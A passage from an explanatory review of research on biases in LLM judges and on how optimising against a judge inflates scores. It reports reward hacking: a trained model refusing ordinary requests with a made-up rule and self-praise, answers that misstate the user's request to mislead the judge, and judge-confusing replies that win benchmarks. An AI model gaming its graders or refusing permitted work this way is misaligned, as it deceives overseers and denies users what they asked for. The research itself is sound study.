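But the baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. Either answer in a pair of outside answers can be the designated one, so the baseline averages half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for position bias but not for a general preference for qualities such as length. If LongCat writes long answers and all judges prefer them, LongCat will appear to favor itself.

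Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge choose between the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. Across four models that strongly favored themselves, the measured bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average for the other three fell by less than 20%. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

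Comparing how different judges rank the same answer removes the effect of preferences they all share. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average, with a mean gap of 1.22 places. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model.

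Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, a middling figure. But the other judges ranked those answers about 2.0 on average, so the largest possible gain was about one place, and Opus gave its answers nearly all of that. A rank-based measure therefore understates self-preference in the strongest model, which benchmark designers often choose as judge.

Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the effect by only 0.09 places, so the cause must be the text rather than the name. Removing the scoring criteria also hardly changed the effect. A physician review was incomplete, so Ansari and colleagues can't say whether the judges or their rivals were closer to expert opinion.

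### Do judges favor their relatives?

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied whether judges favor models from their own family, using four families of open models. To exclude self-preference, they didn't let any judge score its own text. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 questions, in both orders. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting a verdict that changed with the order as half a win for each family.

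| Family answering | Win rate from its own family's judge (%) | Average from the other three judges (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

A more obvious method, comparing how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others, has the same identification problem because it does not separate favoritism from answer quality. By that method the Qwen judge looked heavily biased, at 16.0 points, and the Yi judge looked neutral, at -0.4, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. With the answering family held fixed, as in the table, the two judges were equally partial.

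Awuni and colleagues also had two human raters compare answers without knowing their source. When the researchers added the raters' verdicts to a regression on the pairs where the two agreed, the estimated family preference did not shrink. So the judges' extra support for models in their own family didn't come from merits that the raters also saw. The raters agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, though, so the check could miss small differences in quality.

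A likely explanation is that judges favor text they find predictable. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and the judge rated text from its own family as about twice as probable per token as text from other families. Adding this measure to the regression cut the family coefficient by 61%. That is a correlation, and something else could make the text both predictable and appealing. But if judges do favor predictable text, training a model on a judge's text should raise its scores from that judge somewhat.

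Not all studies find a family effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from judges' scores of the same answers, then tested whether the judges still favored their own families' answers, using three generators. The largest effect was 0.035 standard deviations, well within chance. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, found no strong tendency of judges to pass their own family's answers. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favored their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while Qwen judges marked theirs down by 2.8. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges of answers about images, found mostly positive preferences among Qwen-based models.

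A family link to the judge is therefore an unreliable advantage on its own. It seems to add a few points in open-ended comparisons and possibly none when the judge applies a stated standard, as on a safety test.

### Training on the judge's text

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on preference leakage. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. These copies, called students, started from versions with no chat training so that they would not already have habits from another teacher. The teachers then judged students of different teachers against each other on questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

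Li and colleagues measure the result with a preference leakage score. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge *j* gives the student of teacher *i*. For two teachers who are also the judges,

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)}+\frac{W(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right], \qquad A(i,j)=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2}$$

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points, or 20%, above that. Gemini likewise gives its own student 60% where GPT-4o gives it 40%, so its figure is also 20% above the average, and the leakage score is 20%. Here the score equals the 20-point gap between the judges, but it exceeds the gap when one student is much stronger. For example, win rates of 90% and 70% for the stronger student are also 20 points apart but produce a score of 31%.

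Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality can't create a positive score by itself. The results, in percent, were:

| Student | Teachers, who also judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | -1.5 | 1.4 |
| | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
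| | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4 | 18.4 |

Four of the six pairings have large scores on both benchmarks, and all four involve Gemini. If every judge favored its own student, the pairing of GPT-4o and Llama should have large scores too. Either Gemini accounts for most of the effect, or GPT-4o and Llama write and judge so similarly that each also favors the other's student. In the second case, a developer could train on Llama's answers to raise its score from a GPT-4o judge, and comparing those two judges would not reveal it.

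Leakage also occurs when the teacher and the judge are different but related models. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of relatedness and tested them with Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing, averaging over the two benchmarks:

- **Same model.** The judge wrote the training data. The score was 23.6%.
- **Inheritance.** One of the two models learned from the other. Here a Mistral model first trained on the judge's answers and then wrote the data for a new student. The score was 19.3% when both rounds used the same prompts and 22.3% when they used different ones.
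- **Same family.** The judge was a sibling of the teacher. With GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges the score was 8.9%, and with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro it was 2.8%.

The inheritance result matters most in practice because a developer may train on a public dataset without knowing that its author used GPT-4o, or a model that had itself learned from GPT-4o. The advantage is almost as large when it passes through that intermediate model. Mixing in other data reduces it. The score rose steadily with the share of the training data that came from the judge, and there was no threshold below which the advantage vanished.

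The score also depends on how the student learns from the teacher. It was 23.6% when the student was trained to reproduce the teacher's answers, 5.2% when it learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers by direct preference optimisation, and -2.7% when it only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. So an instruction to imitate the judge would probably gain little, although four examples don't teach much about style, and a stronger model than Mistral 7B might copy them better.

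To find which features of the students' answers produce the advantage, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite them. With Gemini 2.0 replacing the retired Gemini 1.5, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing was 17.5% before rewriting. It fell to 9.0% after the rewriter neutralised the style, 9.8% after it neutralised the format and 11.2% after it changed the wording. In the Llama and Gemini pairing, no rewrite lowered the score by more than about a quarter. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect for self-preference: the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style.

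Neither experiment shows exactly which habits matter, because any rewrite by a third model makes two answers more alike in several ways at once. The judges also don't seem to recognize their students. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse. The answers did contain identifying traces, since a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

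The leakage score uses no human labels. A score of 28.7% shows that two judges disagree, each favoring its own students. People might agree with either judge, so the score does not measure an unmatched gain.

Li and colleagues used human votes only in a separate test of remedies. They collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4 by training, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Measured against the human votes, GPT-4's rate of wrongly picking the related model's answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. This is the best evidence that leakage departs from human preference, but it isn't conclusive, since an unrelated judge might have made the same errors if, for example, the related models' answers were longer.

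Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples lowered the difference to 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the answers did not help, leaving the difference at 18.7 points, which casts some doubt on the idea that surface style explains most of the effect.

### Machine-written text against human-written text

If judges favor familiar text, they may also favor machine-written text in general over text by people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI AI Bias* and, unusually, also showed the material to people. They took 109 product descriptions from a shopping site and 100 abstracts from scientific papers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote new descriptions from a list of each product's features and new abstracts from each full paper. Other models then had to recommend one of two products, or one of two papers for a literature review, where the only real difference was whether a person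 or a model had written the text.

This table gives the percentage of choices that went to the machine-written version. The human figures include answers of "no preference" in the total.

| Text | Written by | GPT-4 chose it | GPT-3.5 chose it | Llama 3 70B chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 88 | 89 | 89 | 28 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 62 | 74 | 64 | 29 |
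| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 77 | 70 | 82 | 60 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 60 | 52 | 54 | 46 |

Counting "no preference" as half a win, people gave GPT-4's product descriptions a win rate of about 32%, while GPT-4 gave them 88%. A seller who replaced a human description with GPT-4's would therefore have an unmatched gain of about 56 points. For abstracts, people also preferred GPT-4's version, with a win rate of 64%, and the unmatched gain was 13 points. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the product experiment shows a bias but call the abstract experiment inconclusive, since GPT-4 may simply write better abstracts.

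Laurito and colleagues describe their human baseline as preliminary. It consists of 214 choices for GPT-4's product descriptions and 279 for its abstracts. Research assistants, not shoppers or scholars, made all of them. The assistants also seem to have picked the description they preferred, while the models picked a product to recommend. These weaknesses could explain the 13 points but hardly the 56. The published version, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that models favored machine-presented items more often than people did.

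The preference for GPT-4's product descriptions has little to do with model family. Llama 3 70B chose them as often as GPT-4 did, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B chose them 95% of the time. GPT-4 also had a much weaker preference for descriptions by GPT-3.5, which belongs to its own family. Models from several developers favored something in GPT-4's descriptions that people disliked, so adding a judge from another family would not have revealed the gap between the models' preferences and people's.

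## How far does a score rise when answers are optimised against the judge?

In the experiments described so far, a researcher picked the property to change, such as length, bold text or an assertive tone. An optimiser skips that step and instead generates variations, has the judge score them, keeps those that score well and repeats. It can therefore exploit preferences that the preference profiles don't describe.

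How far the score rises depends largely on what the optimiser can change. When it could only rewrite the instructions given to a fixed model, scores rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points out of 10, and human ratings hardly changed. When it trained the model itself, the judge's score sometimes approached the maximum while other measures of quality fell. Only two of the experiments below had people rate the optimised answers, and the others mostly compare one judge with another.

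### Revising an essay for its grader

The simplest optimiser is a chatbot that revises its work in response to feedback. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both judge and writer. One copy graded a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. They repeated this five times for each of 23 essays written by people. Three human annotators with a background in the humanities graded each draft by the same criteria, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

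GPT-3.5 and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. After the rewrites, GPT-3.5's scores were much higher than the annotators', and in the last round the annotators' scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas in which both judged the essays to be improving steadily. For depth, detail and style, the annotators either saw no gain after the first rewrite or thought the last few rewrites had made the essays worse.

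Most of this inflation seems to come from grading an essay in the middle of a shared conversation, rather than from a fixed preference of GPT-3.5's. A fresh copy of the model that saw only the finished essay gave scores close to the annotators'. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the grader saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. A benchmark shows its judge only the finished answer, so it would probably not have recorded the rise. As both writer and grader, GPT-4 also scored the rewrites higher than the annotators did, but the gap was smaller and both sets of scores were rising at the end.

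### Tuning the instructions

To raise a benchmark score, an optimiser has to work through the text of the answer. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, did this without touching the model that wrote the answers. They trained a second model to write a preamble, or system message, for each question. The answering model read the preamble and the question and replied. The judge, Command R+ from the company Cohere, saw only the question and the reply and rated the reply from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded outputs more likely, then adjusted the preamble writer to raise the average rating:

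$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim M(\cdot\mid p,q)}\,\big[R(q,c)\big]$$

Here *q* is the question, *p* the preamble, π the preamble writer, *M* the frozen answering model, *c* its reply and *R* the judge's rating. Since *R* doesn't depend directly on *p*, the preamble can affect the rating only by changing the reply.

On MT-Bench, whose questions were not used in training, the preambles raised the rating of Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 7.29 to 7.93. They raised the larger Command R from 7.83 to 8.18 and Llama 3.1 70B from 8.06 to 8.22, though the rise for Llama is barely distinguishable from zero. Hand-made methods raised Command R7B's rating by less. Padding its answers added 0.02 points, and the best method, which showed the judge a first draft followed by a polished version, added 0.32.

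Alazraki and colleagues also had machine-learning experts rate Command R7B's answers on the same scale, without telling them which answers came from the tuned instructions:

| Who rated Command R7B's answers | Without preambles | With preambles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+, the training judge | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | 0.42 |
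| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | 0.31 |
| Human raters | 6.22 | 6.24 | 0.02 |

The unmatched gain is 0.62 rating points (0.64 minus 0.02). Scores from the three held-out judges rose between half and three quarters as much as the training judge's, so a developer who checked the result with any of them would have seen it largely confirmed. The judges come from different companies, which suggests that the preambles' effect depends on something judges have in common.

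The paper reports no margin of error for the experts' average scores, each based on 240 ratings. The experts labelled about 30% of the answers "Poor" and nearly half "Good", so a standard deviation of around 3 points is plausible. If the ratings were independent, the difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of about 0.27. The best estimate is that the experts' scores did not rise, but a real gain of half a point would be just about compatible with the data.

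The judge's rating of Command R7B rose from 3.43 to 6.51 in mathematics, from 6.33 to 7.49 in coding and from 5.25 to 5.89 in reasoning. None of the other five categories moved by more than 0.16. MT-Bench weights its categories equally, so mathematics accounts for about 60% of the overall rise. Writing and the humanities were already rated near 9, which left little room to improve, so the experiment can't measure how much an optimiser would gain on essays.

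Mathematics is also where the rise is easiest to check. Across the three answering models, 45.9% of final answers in mathematics and reasoning were correct without the preambles and 44.2% with them, yet scores rose even though the judge was given the correct answers. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the judge rewarded layout, because the new answers set out their steps in separate paragraphs under clear headings. The accuracy figures pool the three models, so Command R7B could have improved a little while another got worse, but hardly by enough to justify a rise of three points out of ten.

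Preambles tuned for one answering model also raised the other models' scores by 0.11 to 0.39 points. The effect was weaker on Arena-Hard, where Command R7B's score rose from 58.3 to 61.8 with Command R+ as the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, it rose only from 27.6 to 28.8, which is within the variation between runs.

The tuned answers looked normal. Sixteen annotators who knew about this method and five cruder ones marked 14% of the tuned answers as manipulated, compared with 12% of the untouched ones. The preambles for the Command models read like sensible exam advice, but those for Llama repeated the same phrases and still raised the score, so reading a preamble doesn't always reveal what the judge rewards. The method is inexpensive, as the judge's ratings for the longest training run cost about $500.

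### Learning the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an unintended case from several months of automatic prompt improvement in a business. One language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of another, which reviewed contract clauses. The reviewing model decided whether a clause broke policy, quoted the offending text and explained its reasoning. A judge then checked whether that explanation matched the one a human reviewer had written.

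The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser was given no hint of this, but it changed the instructions so that every explanation opened with the same boilerplate, full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the reviewing model's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change. Every edit was within the rules, and compliance jargon is unlikely to look suspicious in a compliance review.

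Testing on new cases, the usual protection against overfitting, would not have helped much. It detects when an optimiser has memorised particular contracts, but the boilerplate will also raise the pass rate on new cases if the same judge scores them.

Some of the extra passes may have been deserved. Wahi also reports that the judge failed an explanation for lacking a standard phrase, even though the model and the human reviewer agreed that the clause was invalid. If that was common, the original 23.1% was too low, and the jargon partly made up for the judge's mistakes. The test sets for this kind of review were also small, with fewer than 20 cases each, so 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The two rates apparently cover different numbers of cases. Each comes from a single run, and Wahi has not released the data, so the case illustrates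 how such a rise happens but is a poor guide to its size.

### Training the model on the judge's scores

An optimiser has the most freedom when it can change the answering model's own weights. Many of the recent experiments use a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them all, and the method compares each score with the rest of the group:

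$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose the judge gives seven of eight answers a 5 and the eighth a 7 because it ends with a compliment. The mean is 5.25 and the standard deviation is 0.66, so *A* is +2.65 for the flattering answer and -0.38 for each of the others. These values would be the same if the flattering answer had scored only 5.1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A very slight preference can therefore steer training when nothing else about the answers changes their scores.

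Training can exploit a feature the judge favors only after the model has produced that feature by chance. Lyu, Zhao and Qin found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) that training first exploits a flaw that the model already produces fairly often and the judge often accepts.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked scores over whole training runs. A judge marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, recording each criterion as met or not, and the weighted total was the reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and on scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers by the same criteria, but its marks were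 not used in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The exploitation rate went from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

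Some of the rise in the rate is expected once a model runs out of real improvements, because the judge's ordinary errors then make up more of the new credit. But the medical model also got worse on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Training against a weak judge still improved the model overall, but by much less than the reward suggested.

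The wrongly credited answers contained no tricks. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out altogether. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but made a different or vaguer point. The proportions were almost the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these errors.

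Even an accurate judge can reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues with a stronger judge. With the rubric, the judge preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%, and rated the trained model's answers lower for factual correctness, relevance and concision. The survey reports that about 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that an answer meets by mentioning something, and a longer answer mentions more. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show which verdict readers would share.

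A panel of judges also has its own biases. A fixed bias cancels out, as it does in the unmatched gain and as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, but a panel could still undervalue whatever the model is learning to do. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise, and used the score without the bonus as the reference.

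In six of eight training runs, the model learned to produce the feature that earned a bonus, and its score including the bonus kept rising while its score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. A model trained on medical questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below both its score of 42.8 before training and the 47.4 scored by a model trained without the bonus.

Arena-Hard scores did not always reflect the damage. On a strict test of following instructions, another model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for one trained without it. On Arena-Hard, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favors the same habits that the planted bias rewarded.

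Similar results appear without a planted bias. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), training against a 3-billion-parameter judge produced very long replies that kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said. The researchers filtered out some of these habits and added a reward based on length, but other habits replaced them. All of these habits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in the training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained models for counselling and creative writing against a reward model. The reward rose throughout, while scores on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The benchmark scores held up longer when a language model read the answers during training and wrote penalties for habits the reward model seemed to favor.

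### When the reference judge accepts the deception too

These studies mostly rely on a stronger judge to reveal a weaker judge's errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a case where that check failed.

The researchers, from Meta and Yale, chose gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and treated its scores as correct. They had it rate answers from 0 to 9 and used about 164,000 of these rated answers to train smaller judges, all Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score straight away. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning along with its score, and were then trained further with rewards for accurate scores. The scores from each small judge then served as the reward for training three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B).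 At intervals, the reference judge scored the chat models' answers to 1,000 new questions.

Most of the chat models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Their scores from the reference judge eventually fell, whatever the size of the training judge, though a larger one generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak first. Neither penalising the chat model for drifting from its original behavior nor giving the training judge a list of criteria written by the reference judge prevented the fall.

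Both scores rose with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges. The reference judge's score climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. A developer who saw only these curves would conclude that the training had worked, because the score from the stronger reference judge also rose on questions the model had never seen.

The researchers then inspected 100 answers from the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The model consistently refused the request, justified the refusal with a rule it had made up, and added a passage approving of its own response. In one example, the request was for an essay about good habits, and the reference judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal the top score. The judge was already instructed to mark down answers designed to win a high score, and adding warnings about this specific pattern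 made no difference.

Greater accuracy doesn't explain why the reasoning judges led to a different result. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3, and a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with the list of criteria scored 89.7. Yet training against the reasoning judge raised the scores the reference judge gave, while training against the non-reasoning judge eventually lowered them. The agreement figures come from ordinary answers, not optimised for either judge.

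Copying the reference judge's reasoning seems to matter. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that step, the chat models' reference scores fell just as they had with the non-reasoning judges. Judges trained on longer reasoning, averaging about 980 tokens instead of 43, led to higher reference scores. The researchers conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning makes a training judge more effective. It is equally possible that a judge trained to reason like another acquires the same weaknesses, so the same answers deceive both. If so, gpt-oss-120b was a poor choice of held-out judge, even though it never scored an answer during the chat models' training.

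That can't be the whole explanation, because the answers also scored well with GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the judge when they tested the Llama model on Arena-Hard v2.0. They also tested a version trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that chose between pairs of answers. The table gives scores with style control and, in brackets, without it.

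| Model | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 (89.3) | 86.8 (80.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8 (99.2) | 86.2 (97.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the rating judge | 89.6 (85.6) | 39.1 (34.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 (88.8) | 55.9 (70.1) |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4 (31.8) | 8.2 (8.7) |

The published results don't include the Llama model's score before training, but Nemotron, a model from the same family almost nine times its size, provides a rough baseline. If the untrained 8-billion-parameter model would have scored no higher than Nemotron, training with the pairwise judge added at least 54 points in creative writing and 78 on hard prompts. Style control lowered that model's scores by only 8 and 11 points, and it raised the scores of the version trained with the rating judge.

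In the pairwise version, the answers instead extended the user's request with requirements they already met, imitated the end of the text and repeatedly praised their own quality. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own, which counted against the other answer.

Nobody collected human votes on these answers, so it is unknown how much of the rise in score came without a matching rise in human preference. For the version that refused ordinary requests, it must be nearly all of it, because few people would prefer a refusal to an essay they had asked for. The pairwise version did respond to the question, and people might have liked some of its answers. The result also depended on the model being trained. With the rating judges, the two Qwen chat models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard.

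Both Llama versions went beyond writing what a judge likes and misled it about what the user had asked or what the rules allowed, which is close to tampering with its prompt. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024; this Zheng did not lead the MT-Bench study) tested outright tampering, using the same irrelevant reply for every AlpacaEval 2.0 question. Replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons, but a reply built to confuse the judge about which text it was comparing reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

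## What makes a gap between judge and people exploitable?

A gap between judge and people becomes exploitable when a writer, or a training process, can readily produce answers that the judge overrates. If the judge overvalues a property that a writer can't add, the disagreement appears in its preference profile but can't inflate its scores. Most of the direct evidence comes from training on mathematics problems, where researchers can count how many wrong answers a judge accepts.

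### A model with three properties

Suppose a judge and people both score an answer by adding up its properties, each multiplied by a weight like those in a preference profile. Call the judge's weights *a*, people's weights *b*, and the change that a rewrite makes to the properties *d*. The rewrite changes the judge's score by *a·d* and people's score by *b·d*, so the part of the rise that people don't share is

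$$a\cdot d - b\cdot d = (a-b)\cdot d$$

Here are some invented numbers for three properties:

| Property | Judge's weight (*a*) | People's weight (*b*) | Difference | How far a writer can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Headings | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Length | 0.3 | -0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The judge and people differ most on accuracy, but a careful writer can raise it by only 0.05, perhaps by correcting a remaining error. That adds 0.08 to the judge's score and 0.04 to people's. Headings and length are easy to add, and one more unit of each raises the judge's score by 0.8. People's score stays the same because their slight liking for headings cancels their slight dislike of length. If the judge and people were both evenly split between the original answer and a rival, the judge would prefer the answer with added headings and length with probability σ(0.8),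 or 69%, while people would remain at 50%. The writer gains 19 percentage points with the judge and none with people, without needing to know more about the subject.

Accuracy would contribute little to such a rewrite even if it were as easy to change as the other two. For a fixed total amount of change, the rewrite that gains most with the judge while leaving people indifferent follows the part of *a* that is perpendicular to *b*:

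$$d \propto a - \frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b \approx (0.02,\ 0.30,\ 0.50)$$

The accuracy term is close to zero because people would also reward extra accuracy, though they give it less weight than the judge does.

The model also helps explain why the two scores often rise together before they separate. When every property can change, one unit of change in the direction of the judge's weights adds 1.70 to the judge's score and 0.76 to people's. Once accuracy has reached its limit, the same amount of change has to go into headings and length, and it adds 0.58 to the judge's score and 0.03 to people's. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes similar geometry in small simulated environments such as grid worlds. Optimisation improves the measured reward until it reaches the edge of what is possible, then moves along the edge, where the true reward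 can fall. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the paper's experiments.

Effort matters for the same reason. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses a linear model in which changing a feature takes effort and everyone has a limited amount of it. Those being scored prefer a scorer that emphasizes features they can easily change, even if those features are meaningless.

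Fixed weights are a simplification, as Kitch and Shah showed in their analysis of paper reviews. The model also leaves out whether a training process would ever produce the winning rewrite.

### Equal gaps, unequal exploitation

Wang and colleagues' planted-bias experiments show that exploitation depends on much more than the size of the gap between judge and people. Every planted feature earned the same bonus, but the model being trained began exploiting the feature after 68 steps in one run and 478 in another, and never did in two others.

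When exploitation starts seems to depend on whether the feature already accompanies good answers. In the runs on following instructions, the favored words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones early in training, and their exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise appearing in a successful answer were about half those for an unsuccessful one, and its exploitation began at step 478. A feature that accompanies good answers spreads at first simply because training rewards those answers.

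A judge's bias may take longer to exploit when the feature it favors is hard for the model to produce, though difficulty does not necessarily prevent exploitation. One planted bias favored a strict output format, which the 4-billion-parameter model produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features. When training exploited this format, its share among high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This evidence comes from six successful runs with one small model.

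### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues predict which flaw training will exploit first from each pattern's exposure. This is the rate at which the model produces the pattern multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it, the share of these bad answers that the judge accepts as good. Multiplying by the number of responses in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded bad answers:

$$\text{rewarded bad answers per step} = N \times \text{production rate} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

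The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using 256 responses per step. Each judge saw the correct answer and decided whether the model's answer matched it. The researchers studied 14 patterns that no judge should accept, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, or a bare claim to be correct. The model produced these on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first mixed them into its fine-tuning data at different rates.

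In one run, two of these patterns competed. In 2.13% of its responses, the model claimed that an advanced analysis had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. In 0.59% of its responses, the model claimed that theorems proved the answer correct, and the judge accepted that claim 90% of the time.

$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3, \qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

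The claim about theorems fooled the judge more often, but the claim about analysis earned more than twice as many rewards and was the first to be exploited during training. This happened at step 60, within the range of 44 to 153 that the researchers had recorded beforehand.

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and exploitation occurred in 12. In all 12, the first exploited pattern was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of those runs and the highest production rate in 2.

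In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern. In two of these, they blocked the pattern that most often fooled the judge, which did not change which pattern won. Blocking the previous winner delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, and then another pattern took hold. Fixing a judge's most obvious flaw may therefore help very little.

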